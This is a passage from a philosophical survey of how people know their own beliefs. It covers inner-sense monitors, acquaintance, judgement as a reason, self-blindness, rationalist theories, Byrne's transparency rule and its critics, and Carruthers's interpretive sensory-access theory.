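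The monitor would also falsify premise B2, since it needs only a causal connection to a belief, and the belief need not be conscious. Boghossian's comparison of thoughts with unmarked coins doesn't rule out the monitor. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) explains that Sydney Shoemaker distinguished two ways introspection might resemble perception. On the "object perception" model, people are aware of a belief as they are aware of a coin, and learn what it is about from its own features. The "broad perceptual" model mainly requires that the belief causes the person's belief about it and could have existed without her noticing. Boghossian's argument works only against the first model. The monitor is connected only to the box where the beliefs are, so it doesn't examine a state to see whether it is a belief.

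But the monitor needs something definite to copy. Juliet's monitor might correctly register that the sentence "the races are equally intelligent" is in her Belief Box, but leave out how she treats her students. If having a belief is mostly a matter of dispositions like these, the copied sentence is poor evidence that she has the belief. The Belief Box account also comes close to assuming that people think in mental sentences, which Boghossian declined to assume.

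Some philosophers also object that reliability is not enough for knowledge. In *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, Smithies uses Laurence BonJour's example of Norman against a related view. Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance, which makes him believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but Smithies thinks he is not justified in believing this. If the manager has only her monitor to go on, she may seem no better off than Norman. But Norman has good reason to distrust sudden convictions about where the President is, whereas the manager's reports of her beliefs usually fit what she goes on to say and do.

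Armstrong accepted the consequence that a scanner could in principle give someone direct awareness of another person's mental states. On his view, each person's scanner just happens to be connected only to her own mind. Whether people have a scanner at all is an empirical question, and Carruthers thinks they do not.

### Knowing a thought by how it feels

Acquaintance theorists think people can be directly aware of their own experiences. On their view, when someone attends to a pain, she doesn't learn of it from anything else, and no process comes between the pain and her awareness of it. This relation, which Bertrand Russell called "acquaintance", is closer than a scanner's relation to the state it scans, since a scanner can break down while that state continues. The idea is most plausible for sensations, because how a pain seems and how it is are arguably the same.

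David Pitt argued in 2004 that people know their conscious thoughts in this way too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the fact that people seem able to tell directly and very securely what they are thinking, and he holds that the best explanation is that thoughts have distinctive feels. On his view, the manager can tell that she is thinking the candidate would be weak, and not that he would be late, because the two thoughts feel different, and she can do so without knowing where the thought came from. A sceptic might suspect that only the words in her head feel different.

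William James raised a more general problem, that a person can be in contact with a state without knowing what kind of state it is. The student in Albritton's example felt the icicle but mistook the feeling for pain. One reply is that a person can attend to a sensation and think "I am now experiencing *this* quality", which leaves little room for misclassification. That may be enough for an itch, but the manager needs to know that her thought is a judgement and not a fear, and she does not learn that by thinking "I am having *this* thought".

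Even if someone can know her judgements by acquaintance, she may not know her standing beliefs that way. In *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, Stoljar borrows Shoemaker's example of someone who can know by introspection that she believes Sacramento is the capital of California, although there may be nothing it feels like to believe this. An acquaintance theorist could say that beliefs do have a feel, or that they consist of tendencies to have states that do, but Stoljar considers both claims controversial. The theorist could instead restrict the theory to experiences and explain knowledge of beliefs in some other way, but Stoljar then asks why that explanation would not work for experiences too.

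So acquaintance alone does little to weaken Argument B. It would give the manager direct knowledge of her judgement, but she would still have to infer her standing belief from it. The inference would be short, and only she could draw it from direct knowledge of the judgement. Pitt is among those who doubt that attitudes are relational. This doubt, if correct, would undermine B1, but it is easier to accept for a thought the manager is having than for the belief she still has when she is asleep.

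### A judgement as a reason

Christopher Peacocke rejects Boghossian's claim that self-knowledge must be based on observation, inference or nothing. Smithies reports that Peacocke calls this "the spurious trilemma", because a conscious state can itself be someone's reason for ascribing that state to herself. A person in pain can judge that she is in pain *because* she is in pain, so her judgment has a basis even though she has neither observed nor inferred the pain.

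Peacocke treats belief similarly. When the manager consciously judges that the candidate would be weak, the judgement gives her a reason to think that she believes it, since judging something is the most basic way of coming to believe it. She doesn't have to notice the judgement first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to an itch, which can be a reason to scratch even for someone who has no further awareness of it.

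Silins's more exact version of the view, in *Judgment as a Guide to Belief*, is that when someone judges that p, her judgement gives her immediate but fallible justification to believe that she believes that p. The justification is immediate in that it does not rely on her justification for any other belief, and fallible in that she could make the judgement without having the belief. For example, someone might judge that her flight leaves at noon, then realise that she did not believe this. If the manager's judgement that the candidate is as good as anyone doesn't match her standing belief, it still gives her some justification for falsely ascribing that belief to herself.

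On this account B2 is false, because a conscious event can give direct knowledge of a state that is not conscious. Silins thinks that describing this as a quick inference ("I have just judged this, I usually believe what I judge, so I believe it") over-intellectualises what the manager does. A child who has the concept of belief but not yet the concept of judgement could still say what he believes. Silins also denies that people infer "I believe that p" from p itself, as Byrne proposes. A conclusion inferred from an unjustified premise is normally unjustified too, but people know their unjustified beliefs as well as their justified ones. For the same reason, the manager can know that she distrusts the candidate even though her reason for distrusting him is bad.

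Silins's main evidence is a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. It is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is". Yet the sentence is not a contradiction, since it may well be raining without the speaker believing it, and anyone else could sensibly say the same thing about her. Silins explains the absurdity as follows:

1. Someone who judges that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it thereby judges that it is raining.
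2. That judgement gives her justification to believe that she believes it is raining.
3. But she also judges that she does not believe it.
4. So one half of her judgement gives her justification to reject the other half.

Silins claims only that such judgements are *usually* irrational. A nervous passenger may conclude by reasoning that her plane will land safely, but find that she still believes it will crash. If she then judges, "We will land safely, but I don't believe it", she may be describing her situation sensibly.

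Annalisa Coliva objects that a judgement can't support a self-ascription in this way, because people cannot tell from how a thought feels whether it is a judgement. The manager's thought that the candidate would be weak, for example, could be a judgement or a fear. If she can't tell which, it is hard to see why she would ascribe a belief to herself in one case and not the other. A reasons theorist could answer that the judgement prompts the self-ascription directly, whether or not she can tell it from a fear. But this makes the judgement's role look much more like that of the input to Nichols and Stich's monitor. Conor McHugh instead replies that judging does have a characteristic feel, which is present whenever ordinary self-knowledge is possible. His reply avoids the similarity to the monitor's input, but it makes the account depend on the same disputed claim about how thoughts feel as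 Pitt's account does.

The account also applies only when someone makes a judgement. Smithies points out that he knows he believes he lives in Columbus even when nothing in his conscious experience concerns where he lives. Silins agrees that judgement may not be the only guide to belief, and suggests that a standing belief might itself justify the matching self-ascription.

### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

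If people know their beliefs through a monitor, someone could presumably lose the monitor and keep everything else, as people can lose their sight without becoming less intelligent. Shoemaker called this condition "self-blindness" and argued that it is impossible. *Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul 2015), a handout, sets out his main argument, which concerns a man named George. George is as intelligent and rational as anyone and has the concept of belief, but he can learn what he believes only in the ways other people could, for instance by watching what he does.

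1. George can see that there is something wrong with "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is".
2. Since he is rational, he avoids saying such things.
3. He can also see that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it's raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
4. If he carries on like this, nothing he says or does will reveal that he lacks ordinary self-knowledge.
5. But if a self-blind person would behave just like everyone else, we can't be sure that everyone is not self-blind.
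6. It is better to conclude that George is not self-blind after all, and that nobody rational could be.

Byrne and Paul doubt the fourth step. Suppose George notices that the cat has come in soaking wet and that the forecast is for rain, but also that he is leaving without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. The cat and the forecast suggest that it is raining, while his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it. George would be puzzled, though an ordinary person would not be. Shoemaker replied that George has overlooked the fact that he *has* good evidence of rain, and people with such evidence usually believe that it is raining. But having evidence involves at least believing it, so George could use this fact only if he already knew some of his beliefs, which he can't if he is self-blind.

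Even if George could pass for normal, he might only be faking self-knowledge. Byrne and Paul compare George to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues so successfully that nobody discovered the condition until 1798. Their success does not show that other people lack red-green colour vision. Similarly, George's method might be a backup that rational people could use if their inner sense failed.

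Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, defends inner sense. She argues that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George, Shoemaker's imagined man who cannot introspect his beliefs, may come to know them from third-person evidence that Shoemaker ignores, and this would explain why he avoids Moore's absurd sentences. Even if every rational person must be able to know her own beliefs, she might know them by inner sense.

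Kind's reply seems right, so Shoemaker's argument does not refute the monitoring account. But George's third step matters apart from that argument. Someone who can answer a question about the weather can very easily say what she believes about it, and Byrne, Moran and Boyle each build an account of self-knowledge around this.

Shoemaker's own account is that, in a rational person who has the concept of belief, believing something partly consists in believing that one believes it. This answers Argument B by denying that the belief and the knowledge of it are separate states that observation or inference must connect. Stoljar objects that even irrational people can have beliefs about what they believe, so being rational can't be part of what such a belief is. He adds that even if having one belief guarantees having a second, this does not make the second justified.

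### Knowledge of one's beliefs as a demand of reason

Smithies keeps the link with rationality but explains it differently. On his "simple theory", the fact that the manager believes the candidate is weak is itself her reason to think she believes it. She need not make a judgement or feel anything, so the theory covers standing beliefs and contradicts B2. It does not cover every mental state. People shown the word "reason" too briefly to see it consciously are more likely to complete "rea-" as "reason" than as "reader". They represent the word unconsciously, but can learn this only from experiments.

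Smithies argues for the theory from Moore's paradox. Suppose the forecast gives the manager good evidence of rain, while her behaviour gives her good evidence that she does not believe it will rain. If both kinds of evidence counted in the usual way, it could be rational for her to believe "It will rain, but I don't believe it will". Smithies thinks this is never rational. He concludes that behavioural evidence cannot make it fully rational for her to be wrong about her own beliefs. On his view, believing that it will rain gives her a decisive reason to think that she believes it.

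This view seems too strict. In a case of Shoemaker's, a normally reliable psychiatrist mixes up her files and tells a man that he has a repressed belief that he was adopted. He has no such belief, and he knows he was not adopted, but it seems sensible for him to accept her word that he has the belief. Smithies answers that this may well be sensible by standards that allow for human limitations, but never by ideal standards. He draws a comparison with logic. An ideally rational thinker would be certain of every logical truth, but an ordinary person may be right to doubt a theorem if experts wrongly tell her it is false.

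According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smithies (2019) defines belief more narrowly to explain how people could know all their beliefs. He takes believing that p to be a disposition to judge that p when one consciously considers whether p. Premise B1 remains true, but the only disposition that matters is one that shows itself in consciousness. On this view, Juliet believes in equality, and her expectations about her students are not among her beliefs. Beliefs become easier to know because much of what was hard to know no longer counts as belief. A critic in The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium* (2021) objects that Smithies therefore does not explain how people know their beliefs in the more usual sense, or whether they generally do.

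Timothy Williamson argues against any view on which believing something always puts a person in a position to know that she believes it. In Silins's version of the argument, Belle's confidence in something fades very gradually over a series of moments, so that she believes it at the start but not at the end. Throughout, she carefully considers whether she believes it.

1. If Belle knows at one moment that she believes it, she must still believe it at the next. Otherwise she would be almost as confident a moment later that she believed it, on almost the same basis, and be wrong. Knowledge can't be that close to error.
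2. Suppose that whenever she believes it, she is in a position to know that she does. Since she is paying attention, she will then actually know.
3. She believes it at the first moment, so she knows that she does, so she believes it at the second moment, and so on to the last.
4. But at the last moment she does not believe it, so the supposition is false.

The argument does not threaten the manager's knowledge of a settled belief, only the claim that such knowledge is available in every case.

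In his 2026 book *The Introspection Principle*, Stoljar defends the principle that, roughly, if you are in a conscious state, you should believe that you are, other things being equal. The principle applies only if it matters to you whether you are in the state, you can form the belief, and you have no overwhelming evidence against it. Someone who sees a figure with a thousand sides need not believe that she sees exactly a thousand, because she can't tell it from a figure with a thousand and one. According to a summary of the book by the podcast Friction, *152. Daniel Stoljar*, he answers Williamson by requiring only that people are generally in a position to know their conscious states.

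Stoljar compares following the principle to following the grammar of one's first language, which people do without being able to state the rules. A person can apply the principle without first checking that she is in a conscious state, just as she can avoid a contradiction without first listing her beliefs. In the sense Stoljar needs, a belief is conscious when a person attends to what she believes, even if believing it does not feel like anything. On this account, Argument B uses "conscious" in two senses. B1 is correct that a standing belief is not a conscious *event*, but the belief can still be conscious in the sense that matters for knowing it directly.

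### Ideal thinkers and real ones

Hilary Kornblith and Cassam doubt that we can learn much about human beings from rationalist accounts, because a thinker rational enough to be guaranteed to know her own mind may be more rational than any human being. This is a serious problem for Smithies, as his comparison with logic shows. An ideal thinker would know every logical truth, but nobody concludes from this that people do. Similarly, even if an ideal thinker would know all her beliefs, that gives us little reason to think that the manager knows hers. Smithies's theory can still explain what would justify her self-ascription, but whether she actually responds to that reason is a question for psychology.

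Stoljar's account is less vulnerable, because it requires no more rationality than people ordinarily have. Most people avoid obvious contradictions and believe what they see, and he thinks that believing they are in their conscious states is a similarly modest achievement. But suppose that the woman who opposed surveillance still opposed it while she defended it. She would seem not to know a belief she was attending to. Stoljar could reply that his qualifications exclude her case, because the altered form was strong evidence against her having the belief. The more such cases the qualifications exclude, the harder it is to test whether people follow his principle.

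The principle also leaves open what happens in a person's head when she conforms to it. Stoljar notes that his theory has the same logical form as Armstrong's, but with principles of rationality in place of psychological laws. He considers this difference decisive because a principle of rationality, unlike a mere regularity, can justify a self-ascription. But a brain might come to conform to the principle by copying beliefs into the frame "I believe that ___". Nichols and Stich would then have described the mechanism, and Stoljar would have explained why its results are rational to accept.

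## Finding out what one believes by considering the facts

If a friend asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you will probably think about armies and alliances, not about yourself. The philosopher Gareth Evans used this example in 1982 to suggest how people know their beliefs. He wrote that a person answers "Do you believe that p?" by doing whatever she would do to answer "Is it true that p?" This is called the transparency method because she is thought to look through her belief, as if through glass, at what it is about.

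Evans's claim that people *must* answer this way is too strong. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, points out that you might instead remember telling someone this morning that war was close, and conclude that you believe it. According to *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review of a book by Byrne, you might also reply that you have never thought about the matter and have no view.

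Barnett suggests in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief* that the friend's question is naturally read as an invitation to talk about the war. Similarly, a stranger who asks "Do you know how to get to Washington Square Park?" wants directions. If she only wanted to find out whether you knew the way, you could say yes without thinking about the route. So although the example doesn't establish how people usually know their beliefs, it makes it plausible that they *can* learn what they believe by considering the facts. This is puzzling because facts about armies don't seem to be evidence about anyone's mind.

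### Byrne's rule

Evans did not explain how a person gets from a conclusion about the war to a conclusion about herself. In his half of Byrne and Boyle, Byrne proposes that she infers the second from the first, using a pattern Gallois had already described, in which "I believe that p" is inferred from the premise "p". The corresponding rule is "If p, believe that you believe that p".

Suppose a colleague asks the manager whether she believes the candidate would be weak.

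1. She thinks about the candidate, and concludes or recalls that he would be weak.
2. She uses "he would be weak" as a premise.
3. She infers "I believe that he would be weak".

Her conclusion is bound to be true, because nobody can infer something from a premise without believing the premise. If the candidate would in fact be excellent, her premise is false, but she still believes it, so she is still right about what she believes. The same goes if she believes it for bad reasons, or because of a resemblance she hasn't noticed. Byrne calls the pattern "strongly self-verifying". (He admits that she could lose the belief between the premise and the conclusion, but the reasoning is too short for this to matter.)

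A conclusion can be true without being knowledge, though, and people don't normally gain knowledge by reasoning from falsehoods. In Barnett's example, a man sees that a barometer reads "low" and concludes that the pressure is low. The barometer is broken, so he doesn't know this even if it happens to be true. One explanation is that he relied on a false assumption. Byrne prefers the explanation that he could easily have been wrong. The manager could not easily have been wrong about her belief, even though her premise was false.

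Byrne concedes that this does not prove that she has knowledge. But he offers the rule as a description of how people mostly form beliefs about their own beliefs, not as a new technique. He thinks we should assume it gives them knowledge unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise.

Byrne's rule avoids Boghossian's regress because its premise is about the candidate, and the manager can reason from it without knowing that she believes it. The rule also gives her privileged access in the narrow sense, which Boghossian doubted inference could provide. Her assistant might have all her evidence about the candidate, but he will often be mistaken if he infers "my manager believes the candidate would be weak" from "the candidate would be weak".

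Byrne also favours the rule because it requires only abilities that people need anyway, namely reasoning and the concept of belief. He argues that if people had a separate monitor for their beliefs, we should expect to find some who had lost it and could still reason normally, and such people do not seem to exist. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people without a monitor might cope so well by using other cues that nobody notices, much as Byrne and Paul suggested with their comparison to red-green colour blindness.

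### Basing two beliefs on the same evidence

Jordi Fernández keeps Evans's idea but removes the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view with someone who sees snow falling. This experience leads her to believe that it is snowing, and it can also lead her straight to the belief that she believes it is snowing. Fernández calls this the "bypass model" because the self-ascription bypasses the belief it describes and rests on that belief's grounds. The self-ascription is justified because people who seem to see snow generally believe that it is snowing.

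Fernández's method avoids the odd step from a fact about the weather to a fact about a mind, but it makes self-knowledge depend more on where a belief came from. If the resemblance made the candidate's answers sound thin to the manager, that impression could support both her belief that he would be weak and her belief that she holds it. But if the resemblance simply left her convinced that he would be weak, she has no accessible ground for ascribing that belief to herself. Byrne's rule would still work, because it starts from what she believes, whatever her grounds. Gertler adds that a person's current evidence may not match her standing belief, in which case Fernández's method will lead her to ascribe the wrong belief to herself.

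### Making up one's mind

Moran thinks Byrne and Fernández make people sound too much like spectators of their own beliefs. In the Blog of the APA's *Looking Without to See Within*, Edward Mark illustrates Moran's view with two ways of asking "What will I have for dinner?" A dinner guest has to find out what the host is cooking, while a diner with a familiar menu answers by choosing. Moran thinks someone who asks what she believes is usually more like the diner. She works out what to believe by considering what is true, and she knows the answer because she has just settled it.

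Moran thinks everyone who deliberates assumes that their reasons will determine what they believe. Without this assumption, weighing reasons would be pointless. His explanation of why considering the facts gives people knowledge of their own beliefs depends on it. If they are entitled to the assumption, they are also entitled to answer the question of whether they believe something by weighing the reasons for and against its truth.

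Byrne objects that people often know their beliefs without deliberating. He knows he believes that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii because he recalls that Obama was born there, and he does not go over the evidence first. *Three Transparency Claims Examined* finds three different claims in Moran's work and concludes that the most plausible one is unrelated to making up one's mind.

Moran also allows that deliberation often fails to determine what people believe, and that they then lose the right to assume that it does. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* objects that the assumption will then often mislead them, and that someone who knows them well may be able to see this when they cannot. The evidence for hidden causes makes this problem worse. The manager thinks her belief rests on the candidate's answers about budgets, but it does not. Moran could reply that his view requires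 only that her *present* reasoning determine what she believes, wherever the belief came from. But a belief sustained by something she hasn't noticed may well survive her reasoning.

Boyle holds that believing something and knowing that one believes it are two aspects of a single state, so there is no step from the belief to knowledge of it. To deliberate about whether the candidate would be weak, the manager must be aware of whether the matter is settled for her or only a hypothesis to examine. If she is aware of it as settled, she is already tacitly aware of her belief, and when a colleague asks, she only has to make that awareness explicit.

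Boyle's view removes the need to justify an inference, but it is hard to reconcile with people's surprise at discovering what they believe. Boyle has to say that they knew all along, and that the knowledge was as inaccessible as the belief. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* treats this as deeply counterintuitive. It argues instead that a single mental *act* can be both a judgment and a self-ascription, so in judging that the candidate would be weak, the manager can also be ascribing that belief to herself.

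The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Victoria McGeer's view that a self-ascription is partly a commitment. People are "actors as well as observers", so they can make their statements about themselves come true. When the manager tells her colleague that she believes the candidate would be weak, she gives him a way to predict what she will do. She then has some obligation to act accordingly, or to tell him if she changes her mind.

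In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people moved further towards a false answer if they had explained it, although many of them went back within a week. McGeer's view might explain this shift as people living up to what they had said. But while keeping a commitment explains why a person's statement becomes true, it does not explain how she could know that it was true when she made it.

### Finding a belief or making one

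Shah and Velleman (2005) point out in *Doxastic Deliberation* that "Do I believe that p?" has two meanings. It can be about what a person *already* believes, before she considers the question, or about what she believes *now*, as she answers it. They compare it with "Do you intend to vote in the next election?" You can truthfully say yes by deciding on the spot to vote, but only if the question is about your intention now, not the one you had before anyone asked.

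Gertler argues that Byrne's rule doesn't help a person find out what they already believe. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining and you look out of the window, you will probably form a belief that you did not have when they asked. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them and, if you succeed, believing that they are wiggling. Your belief will be true, but you won't have learned whether they were wiggling before you tried.

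Shah and Velleman suggest asking yourself whether p and seeing what you are inclined to say, without doing any reasoning. Byrne's reply is similar. He agrees that someone who wants to know what she already believes should not start a new investigation. She should recall the fact, as he does with Obama's birthplace, and then apply the rule.

Gertler answers that considering the facts to find out what you believe is a way of looking inward. You have probably never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but you can draw on what you know about the moon and say at once that you believe there aren't. In one sense you are thinking about the moon, but you are consulting only information in your own mind. She compares you to a diner who looks at a mirror in front of her to see the person behind her. In Gertler's view, you would also need to be able to distinguish the information you already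 had from anything new.

That last demand seems excessive. You can avoid gathering new evidence by answering straight away, but it is harder to avoid drawing new conclusions from old evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, you would need to know which conclusions you had already drawn.

*Eyes Directed Outward* adds the case of a mother who is convinced her son is innocent, although someone caught him stealing. She never investigated, so she has no earlier finding to recall, yet she can say immediately that she believes he is innocent. If she asks herself whether he is innocent and answers yes, she seems to be consulting her opinion and not the facts. This is awkward for Evans's description of the method, but less so for Byrne's rule, because she can still reason from "he is innocent" to "I believe that he is innocent", and she will be right about what she believes.

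A more practical worry is that thinking about a question can change the attitude a person is trying to report. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft studied what happens when people think about why they feel as they do about a romantic partner. People tend to give reasons that are plausible, come to mind easily and are easy to put into words. As Gertler reports, Wilson and Kraft concluded that these reasons may not be representative of what causes the feelings, and so may suggest a different attitude from the one the person started with. People then often change their attitude to fit the reasons they gave.

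Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) describe how this could happen to someone who likes a painting by Monet. When she thinks about why she likes it, she may find it easiest to say that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject. As a result, she may like the painting less, at least for a while. They report evidence of this sequence from several studies.

These researchers studied feelings and asked people *why* they felt as they did. Byrne's rule only requires the manager to ask *whether* the candidate would be weak. If she answers at once, she may avoid the problem. But if she first goes over her reasons, she will consider his answers about budgets and leave out the resemblance, because she doesn't know about it. She might then reach a conclusion that differs from the belief she has been acting on.

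### Right about the judgement, wrong about the belief

Gertler's main example is a man named Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck unless you immediately throw a pinch over your shoulder. As an adult he knows this is a superstition and people often spill salt and come to no harm. But whenever he spills some, he has a sense of doom and feels compelled to throw the pinch. When he is in a self-destructive mood, he spills salt on purpose and skips the ritual. Suppose a friend asks him whether he believes that spilling salt brings bad luck.

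1. Nick considers whether it does.
2. He thinks of all the evidence against it and judges that it does not.
3. He infers "I believe that spilling salt does not bring bad luck".

This correctly reports his present judgement. But it seems wrong as a report of his standing belief, because much of what he does and feels makes sense only if he expects spilt salt to bring bad luck. He would have done better to imagine salt spilling and notice his dread. From that he might have concluded that he still believes the superstition, without considering whether it is true.

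A defender of the method could say that Nick's superstition is not a belief, only something like Gendler's "alief". That would be reasonable if he merely felt a moment's dread, like someone trembling on a glass walkway. It is less convincing given that Nick spills salt when he *wants* bad luck, since he is using the superstition to plan his actions. Byrne has suggested instead that Nick also believes that spilling salt is harmless, so his report is true. Gertler accepts that he may have both beliefs, but replies that the method still misses one of them. If Nick, like Juliet, is in between believing and not believing, his answer overstates how uniform his dispositions are.

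Nick at least knows about his superstition and can watch for it. Suppose the manager rereads her notes, judges that the candidate is as good as anyone, and infers that she believes this. If she keeps leaving him off her lists, the method has given her the wrong answer, as it did Nick. But she doesn't know about the resemblance, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake.

### An inference that looks unreasonable

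Boyle calls the inference from "p" to "I believe that p" "mad". He thinks that a person who infers something must see her premise as a reason for her conclusion. The manager could not see "the candidate would be weak" as a reason to conclude that she believes it, since thousands of people would be weak in the job and she has no beliefs about them at all.

Barnett agrees that the inference is bad, but thinks Byrne could answer Boyle by saying that, on reflection, people would accept p as a good reason in this special case. He offers a different test. If one thing is a good reason to believe another, you can normally accept the second on the supposition that the first is true. For example, if a low reading on a barometer is a good reason to think the pressure is low, you can accept "if the barometer reads low, the pressure is low" before you look at the barometer. But you shouldn't accept "if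 the number of stars is even, I believe that it is even", because if you accepted every sentence of this form, you would be treating yourself as omniscient.

Byrne compares his rule to one in logic that lets one move from "p" to "necessarily p", but only once one has proved p. Such a rule isn't meant for mere suppositions. Barnett replies that the logical rule isn't a good rule of *reasoning* either.

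Gallois tried to defend the inference by arguing that people would be deeply irrational without it. He imagined a creationist who comes to accept evolution. Gallois thought that if she never ascribed the old belief to herself, she could not remember it as something she used to believe. She would instead remember as a fact that life was six thousand years old yesterday, and so contradict herself. Byrne rejects this argument, although it supports his own rule. He thinks she would change her mind without realising it. In Wolfe and Williams's study, students changed their minds about spanking and misremembered their earlier opinion, which suggests that something like this does happen.

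Byrne could also stop calling the step an inference. *Eyes Directed Outward* observes that his explanation of why self-knowledge is secure and why only the person herself can use the method would work just as well if people simply moved from "p" to "I believe that p" without treating the first as a reason for the second. But some mechanism would have to make them do this, and one that takes in a belief and produces the matching self-ascription is very close to Nichols and Stich's monitor. So if Barnett's test is sound, it seems Byrne can keep the rule only by giving up his claim to need nothing beyond ordinary reasoning.

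The review also argues that nobody follows Byrne's rule. Either the star Proxima Centauri has more than two planets or it doesn't. Under the rule, we should believe that we believe whichever is true, yet we are content not to. The obvious repair is to apply the rule only once a person has *concluded* that p. The review objects that she would then have to know what she had concluded, which is the kind of knowledge the rule should explain. This does not follow, because someone who concludes that it is raining can go on to conclude that a tennis match is off without first noting that she has concluded anything.

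### Degrees of confidence

In *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, Tang doubts that considering the facts can explain how people know that they are unsure of something. Barnett gives a reason to share this doubt. If you are fairly sure that it will rain, and rain would stop the tennis match, you can be fairly sure that the match is off. By the same reasoning, Byrne's rule should make you fairly sure that you *believe* it will rain. But if you are only fairly sure about the rain, you may know that you don't yet believe it will rain.

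According to *Eyes Directed Outward*, Byrne deals with such cases by adding two rules. The first is that if you are badly placed to know whether p, you should believe that you do not believe that p. Someone who is nowhere near New Delhi and has had no news from there can use this rule to work out that she has no belief about whether it is raining there. The second is that if your belief has strong or weak credentials, you should believe that you hold it with high or low confidence, respectively.

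Neither rule guarantees a true answer, so people would know how confident they are less securely than they know what they believe. This may be correct, though the review calls it implausible. The manager, for instance, may be much surer that she believes the candidate would be weak than of how strongly she believes it. A more serious problem is that people's confidence often doesn't match their evidence. The man who trusts his fortune-teller might realise that her word is poor evidence and still be certain that he will meet a beautiful stranger. If he followed the second rule, he would wrongly conclude that he had little confidence that he would meet her.

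### Arguments A, B and C

Byrne's rule answers Argument A because the manager can use it without knowing what formed her belief. The answer works as long as the rule leads her from a belief to the matching self-ascription, whether or not that step is really an inference. But recalling her opinion is safer than reconsidering the question, because the hidden cause will not be among the reasons she considers.

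Byrne accepts the claim in Argument B that the manager infers her standing belief. But he denies that she infers it from her feelings, inner speech or behaviour, and so denies that she is doing roughly what her assistant does. Mark is too pessimistic in thinking that the method fails completely for beliefs understood as dispositions. Someone who recalls that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark will usually book the right flight, so her answer is a good guide to her other dispositions. The method becomes unreliable when what a person is ready to say does not match how she is ready to act and feel, as in Nick's case.

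The method does not refute Argument C's conclusion. If Byrne is right, people constantly infer what they believe without feeling that they are inferring anything, so the feeling of directness is a poor guide to how they know. But Carruthers also claimed that, apart from this feeling, there is no good reason to think that people have a special way of knowing their own attitudes. Byrne's rule would be a special way, and his case for it relies on people actually using the rule, not on the feeling. Barnett points out a rival explanation that also needs no special faculty. When the manager considers the candidate, she may say to herself "he would be weak", hear these words in her head, and learn from them what she believes.

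## Accounts on which self-knowledge is self-interpretation

Ryle suggested something similar in 1949. He thought that John Doe finds out about himself in much the same ways as he finds out about Richard Roe. Ryle's evidence included "silent soliloquy", or inner speech, as Byrne explains in a review of Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Doe can learn what he thinks by hearing himself talk in his head, much as he can learn what Roe thinks by hearing Roe talk. The view therefore doesn't have the absurd-sounding implication that Doe has to watch his own behaviour to learn that he is thinking about the weather.

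The psychologist Daryl Bem applied the idea to attitudes in the 1960s. In an earlier experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. Festinger thought that being paid so little to say something they did not believe made them uncomfortable, and that they came to like the task to relieve this "cognitive dissonance". Bem thought that they had inferred their opinion from their own behaviour. A man who praises a task for $20 is probably doing it for the money, but if he gets only $1, he may well mean it. When Bem described the situation to outsiders and asked them to guess the participants' opinions, their guesses followed the same pattern. As with Nisbett and Wilson's observers, this agreement doesn't prove that both groups used the same method. Bem claimed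 only that people rely on their behaviour to the extent that their inner evidence is weak or ambiguous.

The philosopher Krista Lawlor gives inner evidence a larger role. In her example, Katherine wonders whether she wants another child. Thinking about whether having another child would be good may not settle this, since she could decide that it would be and still not want one. But she notices that she lingers over her son's baby clothes, imagines having a second child, and feels a pang when she sees someone else's child. She asks what would explain all this and concludes that she wants another child. Her knowledge is inferential, though nearly all her evidence is private. Cassam likewise holds that people infer many of their attitudes from promptings like these.

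The example is persuasive partly because Katherine is unsure and the question matters to her. People don't go through a similar process to find out whether they believe that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark. So an interpretive account of ordinary beliefs has to explain how people could interpret themselves so quickly that they never notice.

### Carruthers's theory

According to Carruthers's "Interpretive Sensory-Access" theory, people know their own beliefs, decisions and other attitudes through their mindreading faculty, the same part of the mind that works out what others think, want and intend. On this view, the faculty receives only sensory information, such as what a person sees, hears and feels, and the images and inner speech in her head. It cannot inspect the attitudes themselves. It interprets the sensory information using the principles it applies to everyone else, for example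 that people know what they have seen and that their choices reflect their preferences.

Carruthers makes an exception for experiences and feelings. The manager does not have to interpret herself to know that she is seeing a tomato or feeling uneasy. This exception helps him avoid Boghossian's regress, because her interpretation can start from words and feelings.

Suppose a colleague asks the manager whether she believes the candidate would be weak.

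1. She searches her memory for an answer to the question of whether he would be weak.
2. What she finds there leads her to say, aloud or in her head, "I believe he would be weak".
3. She hears these words and interprets them much as she would interpret someone else's.
4. Since nothing suggests that she is insincere, she comes to believe that she has this belief.

On Carruthers's account, the manager's report comes straight from her belief about the candidate, and she learns that she has the belief only when she hears the report. Most accounts reverse this order, so that she first knows what she believes and then reports it. Carruthers agrees with Evans that she answers by thinking about the candidate, but he doesn't think this alone gives her self-knowledge.

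Carruthers argues that although inner speech is often fragmentary, people have a large advantage over other listeners in understanding their own. After a conversation about money, a listener will take "I need to go to the bank" to be about a financial institution, because that concept is already active in his mind. When the words are the speaker's own, the concepts that produced them are already active, so she will nearly always understand them correctly. The two rules described under Argument C then stop her from looking for other interpretations.

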